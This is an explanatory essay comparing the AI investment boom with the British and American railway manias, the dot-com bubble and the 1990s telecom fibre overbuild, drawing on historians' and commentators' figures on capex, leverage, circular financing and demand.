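# The AI investment boom compared with the dot-com bubble, the telecom fibre glut and the railway manias

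## What happened in the railway, dot-com and telecom booms

People debating whether investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is a bubble draw on three precedents: the railway manias of nineteenth-century Britain and America, the dot-com share bubble of the late 1990s, and the building of far too many fibre-optic networks in the same years. A bubble is a period when asset prices rise well above what the assets' future earnings justify, or when people buy mainly because others are buying. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, the economist Tim Harford (2025) treats these as the two most straightforward definitions. The railway and telecom booms also involved heavy capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable, buildings and chips. Too much of this spending produces an overbuild, meaning more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover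 its cost.

### The British Railway Mania of the 1840s

Britain's first modern intercity railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. By 1843 the country had about 2,000 miles of line, and many engineers and journalists thought the network was nearly finished. Then harvests improved, interest rates fell and the established lines raised their dividends. Promoters brought a rush of new schemes to Parliament, whose permission they needed to force landowners to sell. Railway shares more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845 (Quinn and Turner, 2020, *Democratising Speculation*). By then Parliament had 562 new schemes to consider.

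Parliament passed 263 railway Acts in 1846. Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) gives 4,538 miles of authorised line for that year and 9,400 for the four sessions from 1844 to 1847 combined. Popular accounts often attribute about 9,500 miles of proposed line to 1846 alone, which looks like a mistake. Companies never built roughly a third of what Parliament had authorised. The table compares Odlyzko's authorisations with the operating figures in his later paper, *The Railway Mania* (2012).

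| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Yearly revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Building a line took years, so railway companies collected the money for their shares in stages. An investor signed up for a share's full nominal value but put down a deposit of only about 10 per cent. The company demanded the rest in instalments, known as calls, as the works went on. Someone with £100 could therefore commit to £1,000 of shares. Gareth Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, collected daily prices for every railway security on the London Stock Exchange and found that by the end of 1845 investors in the 186 new companies listed there had promised £158.0 million and paid in £15.6 million.

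Small deposits also made the profits look very large. In 1845, subscribers who sold a new share on its first day of trading made 107 per cent on average, after adjusting for market movements. Campbell calculates that the same price rise would have earned them about 7 per cent if they had paid for the share in full.

The calls came in earnest between 1846 and 1848. A holder without the money could sell the share, sell something else, or default, in which case the company could sue or confiscate the share. Across 971 calls, Campbell found that a share did 9.7 per cent worse than the railway index in the week of the call. Over five weeks the gap shrank to 4.7 per cent, so part of the drop probably came from holders selling to raise cash rather than from the line's prospects. Railway capital spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or 6.7 per cent of GDP, in a year when the national government's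 whole budget was about £50 million. According to Odlyzko, investors still expected large profits then and gave up hope only in 1849, when companies slashed their dividends. Even in 1850 the companies spent more on construction than in any year before 1845, because a half-built railway earned nothing and finishing it promised at least a small return.

British railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and fell for more than four years. The best-known index, which covers a small number of established lines, fell from 167.9 to 60.5, or 64 per cent. A wider index, in Campbell and Turner (2012), *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, fell 66 per cent, from 1,984 in August 1845 to 673 in April 1850. Another count puts the fall at 51 per cent, which a narrower choice of companies or an earlier end date could explain. *The Railway Bubble vs. the AI Bubble*,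 a post on the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense, puts it at 85 per cent. About two-thirds is the most reliable estimate because the two scholarly indices are so close.

The railway investments went wrong mostly because promoters underestimated costs and overestimated revenues. Odlyzko estimates that the new lines cost about 50 per cent more to build than planned, that revenues were 30 to 40 per cent lower than expected, and that running costs took half of those revenues instead of the expected 40 per cent. The official projections had offered a return of only about 7 per cent. Taking the middle of the revenue range, these errors reduce it to roughly 2.5 per cent, less than the 3 per cent or so that government bonds paid. The East Anglian Railway did worse than most. Its promoters told Parliament that the line would cost £8,786 a mile, but it cost £18,342.

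Historians still disagree about whether railway shares were overpriced in 1845. Campbell thinks they were not. After adjusting for unpaid instalments, he finds that the new companies' shares never traded at more than 18 per cent above their fully paid-up cost. A dividend of 5.3 per cent would have put them level with companies outside the industry, and established railways were paying as much as 7.2 per cent while prospectuses promised 7.9 per cent. Campbell calls 5.3 per cent a lower bound because it ignores the extra risk and the years of construction without dividends. Odlyzko looks at the whole industry and finds that investors' hopes implied railway revenues rising from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, more than a tenth of GDP. Revenues in 1852 were £15 million. Both can be right, because buyers may have paid a reasonable price for the dividends on offer even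 though the industry had no chance of earning those dividends on a network that size.

The buyers of railway shares were not mainly naive investors. Women and clergymen, who are usually portrayed as the victims, put up 1.2 per cent of the capital in Campbell and Turner's subscription lists, compared with 30.7 per cent from merchants.

George Hudson, the "Railway King" of the Mania, was a Yorkshire farmer's son who inherited a fortune, became a Member of Parliament and ran four of the largest railway companies in Britain. He paid dividends to existing shareholders out of newly raised capital and, according to Harford, had companies under his control buy his own shares at above the market price. Inquiries exposed him in 1849. His seat protected him from arrest for debt while the Commons was in session, but he later fled to France. Charlotte Brontë held shares in one of his lines, the York and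 North Midland. They originally cost £50, rose as high as £120, and had fallen to £20 when she wrote about them in 1849.

Odlyzko argues that false accounts hid the poor returns for a time but did not cause them, since profits also plummeted at honest, well-run railways that had joined the expansion. Many Victorians had blamed the whole crash on Hudson.

### The 1830s, the 1860s and the American panic of 1873

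In *This time is different* (2010), Odlyzko describes the railway mania of the 1830s, which was smaller than that of the 1840s, as giant, wildly speculative and profitable. At first it looked like a poor investment. Construction costs overran by about half, and at the end of 1841 even a railway newspaper admitted that almost any other use of the money would have paid better. Then dividends rose, and investors who had kept their shares earned more than the market return. That recovery seems to have harmed investors a few years later. When shares slid from 1846 onwards, holders remembered the last slump and assumed that prices would recover once companies stopped calling for further payments on the shares.

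Britain had a third railway mania in the 1860s. The public still wanted more railways but was very reluctant to buy their ordinary shares. Contractors and finance houses instead raised money through bonds and preference shares, which pay dividends before ordinary shares do, and devised ways around Parliament's rules on borrowing. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) estimates that this mania absorbed about £170 million, compared with £160 million in the 1840s and £80 million in the 1830s. The network grew from about 10,000 miles in 1860 to 15,000 in 1870. The finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866, and railway shares crashed again in 1867. Investors lost heavily, and of the three British manias, only that of the 1830s rewarded people who held on to their investments.

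In the United States, the great railway boom followed the Civil War. Railway companies laid about 35,000 miles of track between 1866 and 1873, helped by government land grants and by bonds that bankers sold in America and Europe. Jay Cooke, the banker who had sold the Union's war bonds, agreed to finance the Northern Pacific, a line meant to run from the Great Lakes to the Pacific through country with very few customers. When he could not sell the bonds fast enough, his bank lent the railway its own money, and the bank failed on 18 September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange then closed for ten days. Of the country's 364 railway companies, 89 went bankrupt, and the depression that followed lasted until 1879.

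Banks' involvement may explain why the 1873 crash spread so much further than the British crash of the 1840s. The historian William Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they largely did in the 1840s. That is broadly fair, though Britain had a severe financial panic in the autumn of 1847, which people at the time partly blamed on the railways' demand for cash.

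### The dot-com share bubble

The dot-com bubble was mainly a bubble in share prices. The World Wide Web opened to the public in the early 1990s, and by 1995 more than 40 million people were using the internet. Venture capital was plentiful, and companies could sell shares to the public before making a profit or, in some cases, finishing a product. Many companies followed the motto "get big fast". They gave goods away or sold them at a loss, spent heavily on advertising, and expected to raise prices once they had won customers.

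The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange where most of these companies listed, rose nearly 600 per cent from about 750 at the start of 1995 to a peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. Accounts that give a rise of 400 per cent generally measure from about a year later. At its peak, the index traded at around 200 times its companies' earnings, whereas Japan's Nikkei had peaked at about 80 times earnings in its own bubble.

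No single event ended the dot-com boom. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates, and in late March 2000 the financial weekly *Barron's* warned that internet companies were running out of cash. Companies that relied on selling new shares had no other source of money once investors stopped buying. By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen 78 per cent from its peak, which it did not regain until 2015.

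Pets.com, an online pet shop backed by Amazon, went out of business in November 2000, nine months after its shares began trading. Investors had valued Amazon at more than $14 billion in 1998, when it had yet to make a profit. Amazon survived, but its shares lost over 90 per cent from their peak before it reported its first profitable year in 2003.

### The telecom overbuild

Telecom companies had spent their money on physical networks, which distinguishes their bust from the overlapping dot-com crash, though people often treat the two as one. In the five years after the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry to more competition, companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Odlyzko estimates that long-haul fibre networks in the United States accounted for about $100 billion of that. Companies laid more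 than 80 million miles of fibre, counting each strand in a cable separately.

They did so partly because of a false statistic. Executives at WorldCom, a long-distance carrier that owned the internet network UUNET, said for years that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown at about that pace for a short spell in the mid-1990s, but after that it doubled about once a year. Over five years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 32, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 300,000. In May 2000, Mike O'Dell of UUNET was still citing the 100-day figure and forecasting that traffic would grow at least a million-fold over the next five years. Odlyzko considers the fibre investors' mistake far more glaring than the railway investors', because the fibre investors could have foreseen their ruin with a very simple argument.

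Better optics then added to the glut. A technique called wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own signal. With 80 colours at 10 gigabits per second each, a strand that had carried a single 2.5-gigabit signal could carry 800 gigabits per second, or 320 times as much. Engineers only had to change the equipment at the ends of the line and the amplifiers along it. So even where traffic did grow, a carrier could handle it by upgrading the few strands already in use, without using the rest. Each improvement in the equipment added capacity, which pushed prices down.

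Vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in its customers, hid weak demand for a while. Equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent to young telecom companies, which spent the money on the lenders' equipment, and the lenders reported the sales as revenue. When a customer failed, the supplier lost both the loan and future orders. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless carrier that went bankrupt in April 2001.

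Global Crossing, which had built a network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Its founder, Gary Winnick, had sold shares worth $748 million before the crash. WorldCom followed in July, weeks after admitting to a huge accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had recorded everyday running costs, chiefly the fees it paid to use other companies' lines, as capex. Running costs reduce profit at once, while capex reduces it over many years through depreciation, the yearly charge for an asset's loss of value over its useful life. Recording the costs as capex therefore allowed WorldCom to report profits when it was making losses.

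Investors in the failed companies' bonds recovered just over 20 per cent of their money. The cable remained in place, and later owners could buy it cheaply. Most of it was dark fibre, which is optical cable that has been laid but carries no traffic. The usual estimate is that 85 to 95 per cent of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still dark four years after the crash.

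## How sceptics and optimists use the comparison

Someone who calls AI a new railway mania or a second dot-com bubble may mean that AI assets are overpriced, that the technology will disappoint, or that society will end up worse off. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

The internet after 2000 shows that a technology can succeed even when investors have overpaid for it. Share prices had plainly been too high. The Nasdaq rose 86 per cent in 1999 alone (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*), and people who bought at the peak waited fifteen years for the index to recover. Yet the web changed commerce and daily life, and Google, Facebook and Amazon eventually made enormous profits from it. Society did not lose on balance, because most of the gains went to people who used the internet rather than to the investors who had financed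 it.

Economists call such gains spillovers, meaning benefits from an investment that go to people other than the investors. The economist William Nordhaus, whose work Harford cites, estimated that innovating companies in the United States captured 3.7 per cent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to others, mostly consumers. If AI follows that pattern, its investors could do very badly while the public gains. But Nordhaus's figure is an average, so it cannot show that any particular technology will be worth its cost.

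The economist Paul Krugman (2026) makes the same distinction when he defines a bubble in *Lunch Money with Paul Krugman and Heather Cox Richardson*, a conversation recorded on 20 May. He means investment that has "no realistic chance of paying off" commercially, whatever it does for society, but that people keep making because others are making it.

### A repeat of the late 1990s

In *Technology Bubbles*, an essay of 12 October, Krugman (2025) describes a boom in which a new technology attracts huge spending, share prices soar, and the bust brings on a recession. He then identifies it as the Railway Mania. He notes that the enthusiasts of the 1840s were right that railways would transform society, but their shares still lost most of their value. He leaves AI's long-run effects aside as "an entirely different subject" and looks mainly to the telecom boom of the 1990s for guidance.

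In May 2026 Krugman still thought that AI would most likely never earn enough to justify the money going into it. But he also noted that only a handful of companies compete in American AI, whereas hundreds competed in the dot-com years. He therefore saw a "not that remote" possibility that one, two or three of the AI companies would become very profitable monopolies.

The other difference Krugman noticed is less encouraging. People took up the internet gladly, but many employees use AI because their managers tell them to, and he could not think of a precedent for that. Such demand can disappear when the managers change their minds. In *The Chips Are Down*, a talk he gave during a fall in chip shares in summer 2026, he thought this had begun to happen. Companies that had been scoring workers on how much AI they used were now telling them to economise, because AI developers had started charging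 more for heavy use.

He called the fall a possible "quasi-bubble quasi-bursting" and warned against reading much into it. An index of semiconductor companies had dropped almost 8 per cent in a day but was still up 157 per cent over the year. He also suggested that businesses might be finding that cheaper models, which need less computing power, were good enough. That would hurt whoever had paid for the data centres without giving users any reason to be disappointed.

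In early 2025, Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, likened the AI market to that of 1998 or 1999. He was more careful that November, when he said there was "definitely a bubble" but that it did not perfectly match 1929 or 1999 and that nothing had pricked it yet (Fortune, 2025).

In Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (3 June 2026), Dalio explains that a company facing a great new technology can either spend heavily to win market share, without worrying whether it is spending too much, or spend too little and lose its place. On this view, each company may be acting sensibly even though together they build too much.

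Ray Dalio explains how bubbles end by distinguishing wealth from money. A company can raise $50 million at a price that values the whole business at $1 billion, and its founder becomes a billionaire on paper although nobody has paid a billion dollars. Holders must sell to spend that wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*, reports an example from August in which an investor borrows against an AI stake worth $100. Many holders then need cash at once, the price drops to $25, and the investor still owes the whole loan.

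Dalio expects rising interest rates or a large supply of new shares to start the selling. Both fit the crash of 2000 well. On 7 October 2026 he said the bubble was close to bursting (IANS, *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst*, 2026). American share indices reached record highs that same week. By 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 10 per cent from its record, a much smaller fall than the Nasdaq's after 2000. Dalio had by then been warning for almost two years, so his timing deserves less credit than his explanation.

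Dalio is not sceptical about the technology itself. In September 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that AI would be one of the biggest productivity-enhancing forces ever and also a bubble with devastating effects on many people. He also worries about society, mainly because he expects a few people to collect most of the wealth, which could happen even if AI works brilliantly and its shares never crash.

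### Sceptics who think the comparison flatters AI

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, thinks the dot-com comparison is too hopeful. In *‘Complete hogwash’*, a 2026 interview with IT Brew, he complains that AI companies "desperately want people to think that this is like the dot-com bubble". The dot-com bubble left useful infrastructure behind, but Zitron does not believe that AI data centres will do the same, since he sees almost no other use for their chips. He also rejects forecasts of profits in 2030, arguing that after more than a trillion dollars of spending, AI would already have turned into something if it was ever going to. He expects ordinary investors to suffer as a result.

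Zitron's case against the technology is the weakest part of his argument. He conflates the complaint that AI companies have no sound business model with the complaint that AI has no future. The dot-com years are the standard example of unsound businesses built on a technology that did have a future. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* makes this point, noting that the internet really was going to be a big deal even as particular companies' valuations soared. AI has also kept improving. In January 2026, the White House cited figures showing that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every seven months for six years.

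Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, doubts large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rather than AI in general. In *The AI bubble is all over now baby*, from late 2025, he argued that these models cannot be reliable without an internal model of the world, and that unreliable products earn limited profits. He expected the AI boom to collapse in 2026.

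In the *Financial Times* in June 2026, Marcus rejected the railway comparison because most chips lose value as better ones appear, and suggested that AI companies would come to resemble airlines (summarised in Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). Airlines compete fiercely, earn small margins and depend on expensive equipment made by other companies. AI developers likewise sell nearly identical products and so end up in price wars. Marcus allowed that some reliable and safe form of AI "might well be worth the investments".

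The airline comparison gives good reason to doubt AI's profits but little reason to doubt its usefulness. Air travel has been hugely valuable to passengers, partly because competition keeps fares down at shareholders' expense. If AI goes the same way, Marcus will be right about the shares, but customers will still get cheap AI.

On 13 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the latest share prices "sure look like a bubble popping to me", with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, down 29 per cent in six months. He conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he had expected and that the models might be improving, though perhaps not quickly enough to justify the trillions going into them. Three days later he was surer that the bubble had popped. Falling shares support his view that prices were too high, but they are not evidence that the models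 are unreliable, just as the crash of 2000 was not evidence that the web did not work.

Odlyzko, the historian of the railway manias, objects to the comparison for a different reason. He told Harford in November 2025 that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were supposed to do, whereas with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". Krugman made a similar point in May 2026, calling it unprecedented to invest trillions in a technology when nobody quite knows how it works or what it will do.

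Odlyzko's objection may be a little generous to the Victorians. Harford notes that promoters in the 1830s were pushing sail-powered trains and rocket-powered locomotives that would travel at several hundred miles an hour. By the 1840s investors knew exactly what a railway was for, but by Odlyzko's own estimates they still misjudged its costs and revenues badly enough to ruin the investment. His objection is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts about AI, including the gloomy ones.

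### Paying customers and profitable builders

The usual answer to the dot-com comparison is that AI companies are better businesses than the dot-coms were. Jerome Powell made this argument in autumn 2025, when he was chair of the Federal Reserve, saying that AI companies had real revenue and that building data centres was adding to economic growth. Nvidia's results that November seemed to support him. Its quarterly revenue was 62 per cent higher than a year earlier, and it described demand for its newest chips as "off the charts".

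In August 2026, Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, argued that earlier investment booms had squeezed company profits, but that American profit margins were now near record highs and companies had entered this boom with strong finances. Those companies include the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Most of them had large, profitable businesses before the AI boom, which Global Crossing and Pets.com never had.

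Revenue growth has also made at least one prominent commentator less sure that AI is a bubble. The journalist Derek Thompson had followed the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that technologies of this kind tend to produce a financial bubble first and a revolution afterwards. In 2025 he was convinced that AI would be one of the biggest bubbles in modern capitalism. By March 2026 he had doubts, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, were adding billions of dollars in revenue within weeks. His guest in The Ringer's *Yes AI is a bubble there is no question* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky, had become more convinced that AI is a bubble.

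One good reply from sceptics is that the profits may be temporary. Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, is among the best-known critics of the bubble view, but even he has raised this possibility. On 3 August 2026 he said he still saw no valuation bubble in technology, but added that "there may be an earnings bubble". In an earnings bubble, investors pay a normal price for profits that are temporary, whereas in a valuation bubble they pay too much for each dollar of profit. The chipmaker Nvidia's profits come largely from other companies' capital spending. Nvidia records a sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years of depreciation, so the two companies' combined profits look highest when construction is fastest. If the buyers stop ordering, Nvidia's profits will fall, and shares that looked reasonably priced will turn out to have been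 expensive.

The other reply is that the customers' money comes largely from the hyperscalers themselves. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, written in about August 2026, Ed Zitron concludes that the hyperscalers are largely paying themselves and that there is little real demand for AI. He cites bank analysts' estimates of where their AI revenue comes from. Barclays expected OpenAI and Anthropic to provide 73 per cent of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, though UBS's estimate was lower at 59 per cent. Wells Fargo put the two developers' share of Microsoft's AI revenue at 70 per cent or more. Both developers rely on outside investors, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

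The estimates show a worrying dependence on two customers, and the money that returns to its lender resembles the telecom industry's vendor financing. But Zitron's conclusion about demand goes too far. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers partly to serve paying customers, so some of that 73 per cent reflects ordinary demand. Finding out how much would require comparing what the two developers earn from customers with what they spend on computing.

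Events in the second half of 2026 weakened the optimists' position without refuting it. By October nearly all Federal Reserve policymakers were expressing concern about AI-related debt. That does not contradict Powell, since a company with real revenue can still borrow too much. In November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, called Nvidia the "bank" behind the boom because it had financed so many of its own customers, and predicted that it would now stop financing them. Healthy balance sheets at an industry's largest companies do little to protect the smaller companies that depend on them for money. They make the hyperscalers more likely to survive a bust, but survival would not mean that their data centres had been good investments.

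### The railways as encouragement

Optimists about the railways tend to give more weight to what the country gained than to what shareholders earned. The Victorian historian John Francis wrote that "It is not the promoters, but the opponents of railways, who are the madmen." Jeff Bezos has more recently made a similar argument by distinguishing industrial bubbles from financial ones.

In January 2026 the White House published a paper called *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to how industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest in the nineteenth century. According to the summary by AI News (2026), the paper credits AI investment with raising American GDP by 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025 and compares this with investment in the railways. It argues that long-term growth depends on productivity, that AI will raise it, and that countries which lead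 in AI investment and adoption will grow faster than average. Its estimates range from single-digit increases to 20 per cent higher productivity within a decade, with some scenarios far beyond that.

The paper's comparison is about national growth, so a fall in AI shares would not refute it. But the 1.3 per cent is weak evidence for the growth the paper predicts, because GDP includes construction spending even if nobody uses the building. Britain's railway spending peaked in 1847 on lines that never earned a decent return. Krugman adds that much American AI spending goes on imported chips and equipment, so it does less for the domestic economy than its size suggests. The long-run case has to rest on AI's effect on productivity, which is very uncertain, as the paper's wide range of estimates shows.

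Historians also question how good a precedent the railways are. William Quinn told Harford that Britain got a very inefficient network, which still causes problems today, because it financed its railways through a bubble instead of planning them centrally as much of Europe did. A badly planned network can be better for a country than none, as optimists usually argue, and still be worse than a more carefully built one, as critics usually argue.

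### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is over questions of fact about scale, funding and demand. The question about scale is whether the spending is in proportion to what customers will eventually pay, since a large share of GDP could equally be a sign of growth or of overbuilding. On funding, DeQuadros emphasises profits and strong balance sheets, while Dalio and Marcus emphasise debt and money from suppliers. On demand, Thompson was impressed by how fast AI revenue was growing, while Zitron asks whether the money originally came from customers or from investors.

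Krugman pointed out in May 2026 that canals, railway tracks and dark fibre all remained usable after their investors had lost money, and warned that AI's chips and software may become outdated much sooner. If he is right, the AI boom could lead to similar losses and leave much less behind.

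## Where the AI boom matches the earlier ones and where it differs

### Scale

American AI data centres will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, wrote the paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September. His total averages 3.63 per cent of US GDP a year, a larger share than any earlier American infrastructure boom took. He gave the averages for those booms in the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question*, which is transcribed in Chinese in 许's *史上最大投资潮！*. The table compares those averages with the figures in his March draft.

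| Average yearly investment, % of US GDP | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8 | 3.63 |
| Railways | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.2 (1870–1890) |
| Highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | 1.1 (1950s) |
| Telecom and fibre | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.1 |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | 0.5 |

The AI boom's lead over the railway boom is fairly uncertain. In the March version, the projected AI boom was about a sixth larger than the railway boom, and in the autumn version it was about two-thirds larger, mostly because the AI projection had grown. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the historical estimates do not all use the same definitions and that his railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The lead over the telecom boom is more certain, since the projected AI boom is more than three times as large in both versions.

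A bigger problem is that Van Nieuwerburgh compares a forecast with booms that actually happened. He expects builders to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. In March the country had about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction. The plans resemble those for British railways in the 1840s, when Parliament authorised 9,400 miles and companies never built roughly a third of them. If a third of the AI spending also failed to happen, the yearly average would drop to about 2.4 per cent of GDP, close to that of the American railways. Van Nieuwerburgh did test the effect of faster economic growth, which could lower the average to about 3 per cent, but that test doesn't change the amount built.

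Averages also understate spending in the peak years. Van Nieuwerburgh said on the podcast that American railway investment exceeded 4 per cent of GDP in some years. A working paper from William & Mary, an American university, gives 4.31 per cent for 1848 to 1854, though tripletao, who quoted it on an internet forum, found it unclear which years' investment the figure counts. Britain's railway spending reached 6.7 per cent in 1847. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator allows for such peaks in Washington Monthly's *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026), ranking AI above every American capital project except the Louisiana Purchase and "maybe the peak of railroad construction".

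Current spending makes a fairer comparison than the forecast. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), puts AI spending at 2 to 3 per cent of GDP for the next few years. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis of 914 AI companies, gives 2.44 per cent for the capex of the four largest technology companies, though some of that spending is on projects abroad or unrelated to AI. On these figures, AI spending as a share of GDP is about the same as in an average year of the American railway boom, well below that boom's busiest years, and already about twice the telecom average.

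### Funding

The clearest difference between the AI and telecom booms used to be that the hyperscalers could pay for construction themselves, but this difference is fading. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which is more than the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly rely on lenders and on outside investors who own data centres and lease them out.

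Meta's Hyperion project shows how debt magnifies owners' losses. Meta owned all of the planned two-gigawatt campus before selling 80 per cent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 against assets worth about $30 billion. That leaves the owners with a stake of about $3 billion, which a 10 per cent fall in the campus's value would reduce to nothing. If they had borrowed only a quarter of the cost, the same fall would have reduced their stake by about 13 per cent.

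Meta is the only tenant. It has agreed to five four-year leases, which run from 2029 to 2049, but it can leave whenever one ends. If it does, Beignet puts the campus up for sale and Meta covers any shortfall below a guaranteed price. Meta must therefore either keep paying rent or honour the guarantee. American accounting rules let it leave both obligations off its balance sheet for now, because neither is probable enough on its own. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum". He cites the credit rating agency Moody's, which found that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which do not appear on their balance sheets.

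The guarantee makes the bonds safer than the 90 per cent debt suggests. If Meta left and the campus sold for a low price, the lenders would lose money only if Meta could not pay. Standard & Poor's rated the bonds one notch below Meta's own debt. The bonds yield 6.58 per cent, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid by borrowing directly, which adds over $5 billion in interest. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost to keep looking like a software company, because investors pay more for those.

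Hyperion's small share of equity resembles the 10 per cent deposits that railway investors paid in 1845, but those investors still had to find the rest of the money, whereas Beignet has already borrowed it. The American railways of the 1870s are a closer match because they depended on bonds.

Circular deals are harder to distinguish from the telecom precedent. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* describes how Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and CoreWeave spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Lucent's loans to Winstar worked in much the same way. CoreWeave's main customer, Microsoft, is very rich and provides as much as 70 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue, but that helps only while Microsoft needs the space. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that if demand shrank, hyperscalers might move work from rented data centres into their own, and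 CoreWeave has $34 billion of lease payments due through 2028.

How far a bust would spread depends largely on the banks. William Quinn's view is that bubbles do less harm when banks stay out of them, but Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count shows banks holding $700 billion to $800 billion of the roughly $1.4 trillion lent to structures of this kind. These figures are total holdings rather than likely losses, and some of the borrowers are very safe. Even so, AI no longer fits the pattern of the 1840s railway mania, when banks largely kept away.

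The Bank of England is also worried about AI borrowing. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this could make it easier for stress in one area to spread. New Left Review quotes a similar warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which thinks hidden borrowing could make the damage larger than earlier booms suggest.

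Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call the risk systemic, meaning a threat to the whole financial system. In 2008, investment vehicles had funded long-term mortgages with short-term debt and collapsed when lenders stopped renewing it. Hyperion's debt lasts for two decades, so its lenders cannot suddenly refuse to renew it. This argument is good, but it depends on borrowers continuing to issue long-term debt. According to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. That might help the government bond market, but AI companies would have to refinance sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh's main complaint is that nobody can yet tell whether a bust would look like 2001, when shares crashed and banks survived, or like 2008.

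### Demand

The best evidence against a repeat of the telecom bust is that AI data centres already have paying customers. Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Their article, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, published on 30 November in the technology newsletter Exponential View, argues that past busts came when companies built ahead of paying customers, and that AI companies have not yet done this.

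The same target looks harder to meet two years ahead. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for that period, revenue must grow by 64 per cent a year, to about 2.7 times today's level. If covering them means just breaking even, yearly costs will have risen to about 3.8 times today's level.

The 143 per cent ratio of revenue to cost leaves out money that companies are spending on unfinished data centres, a serious omission during a construction boom. It also doesn't show where customers got their money. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of their computing with investors' cash, as Zitron complains, and that money counts as infrastructure revenue when it reaches a cloud company. The yearly cost also depends on how long chips last. 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵！* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank, in its December outlook, also questions whether all the demand for computing comes from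 end users.

A railway investor could have found an equally comforting ratio in 1845, when established lines were paying good dividends. The trouble came from the lines that had not yet opened. By 1850, 2.6 times as many miles were in service, and each mile earned 40 per cent less. AI companies have one advantage over the railways, which had to finish a half-built line before it could earn anything. Warren and Gildea note that buyers can still cut orders for chips that have not arrived. Doing so would protect the buyers but reduce Nvidia's sales.

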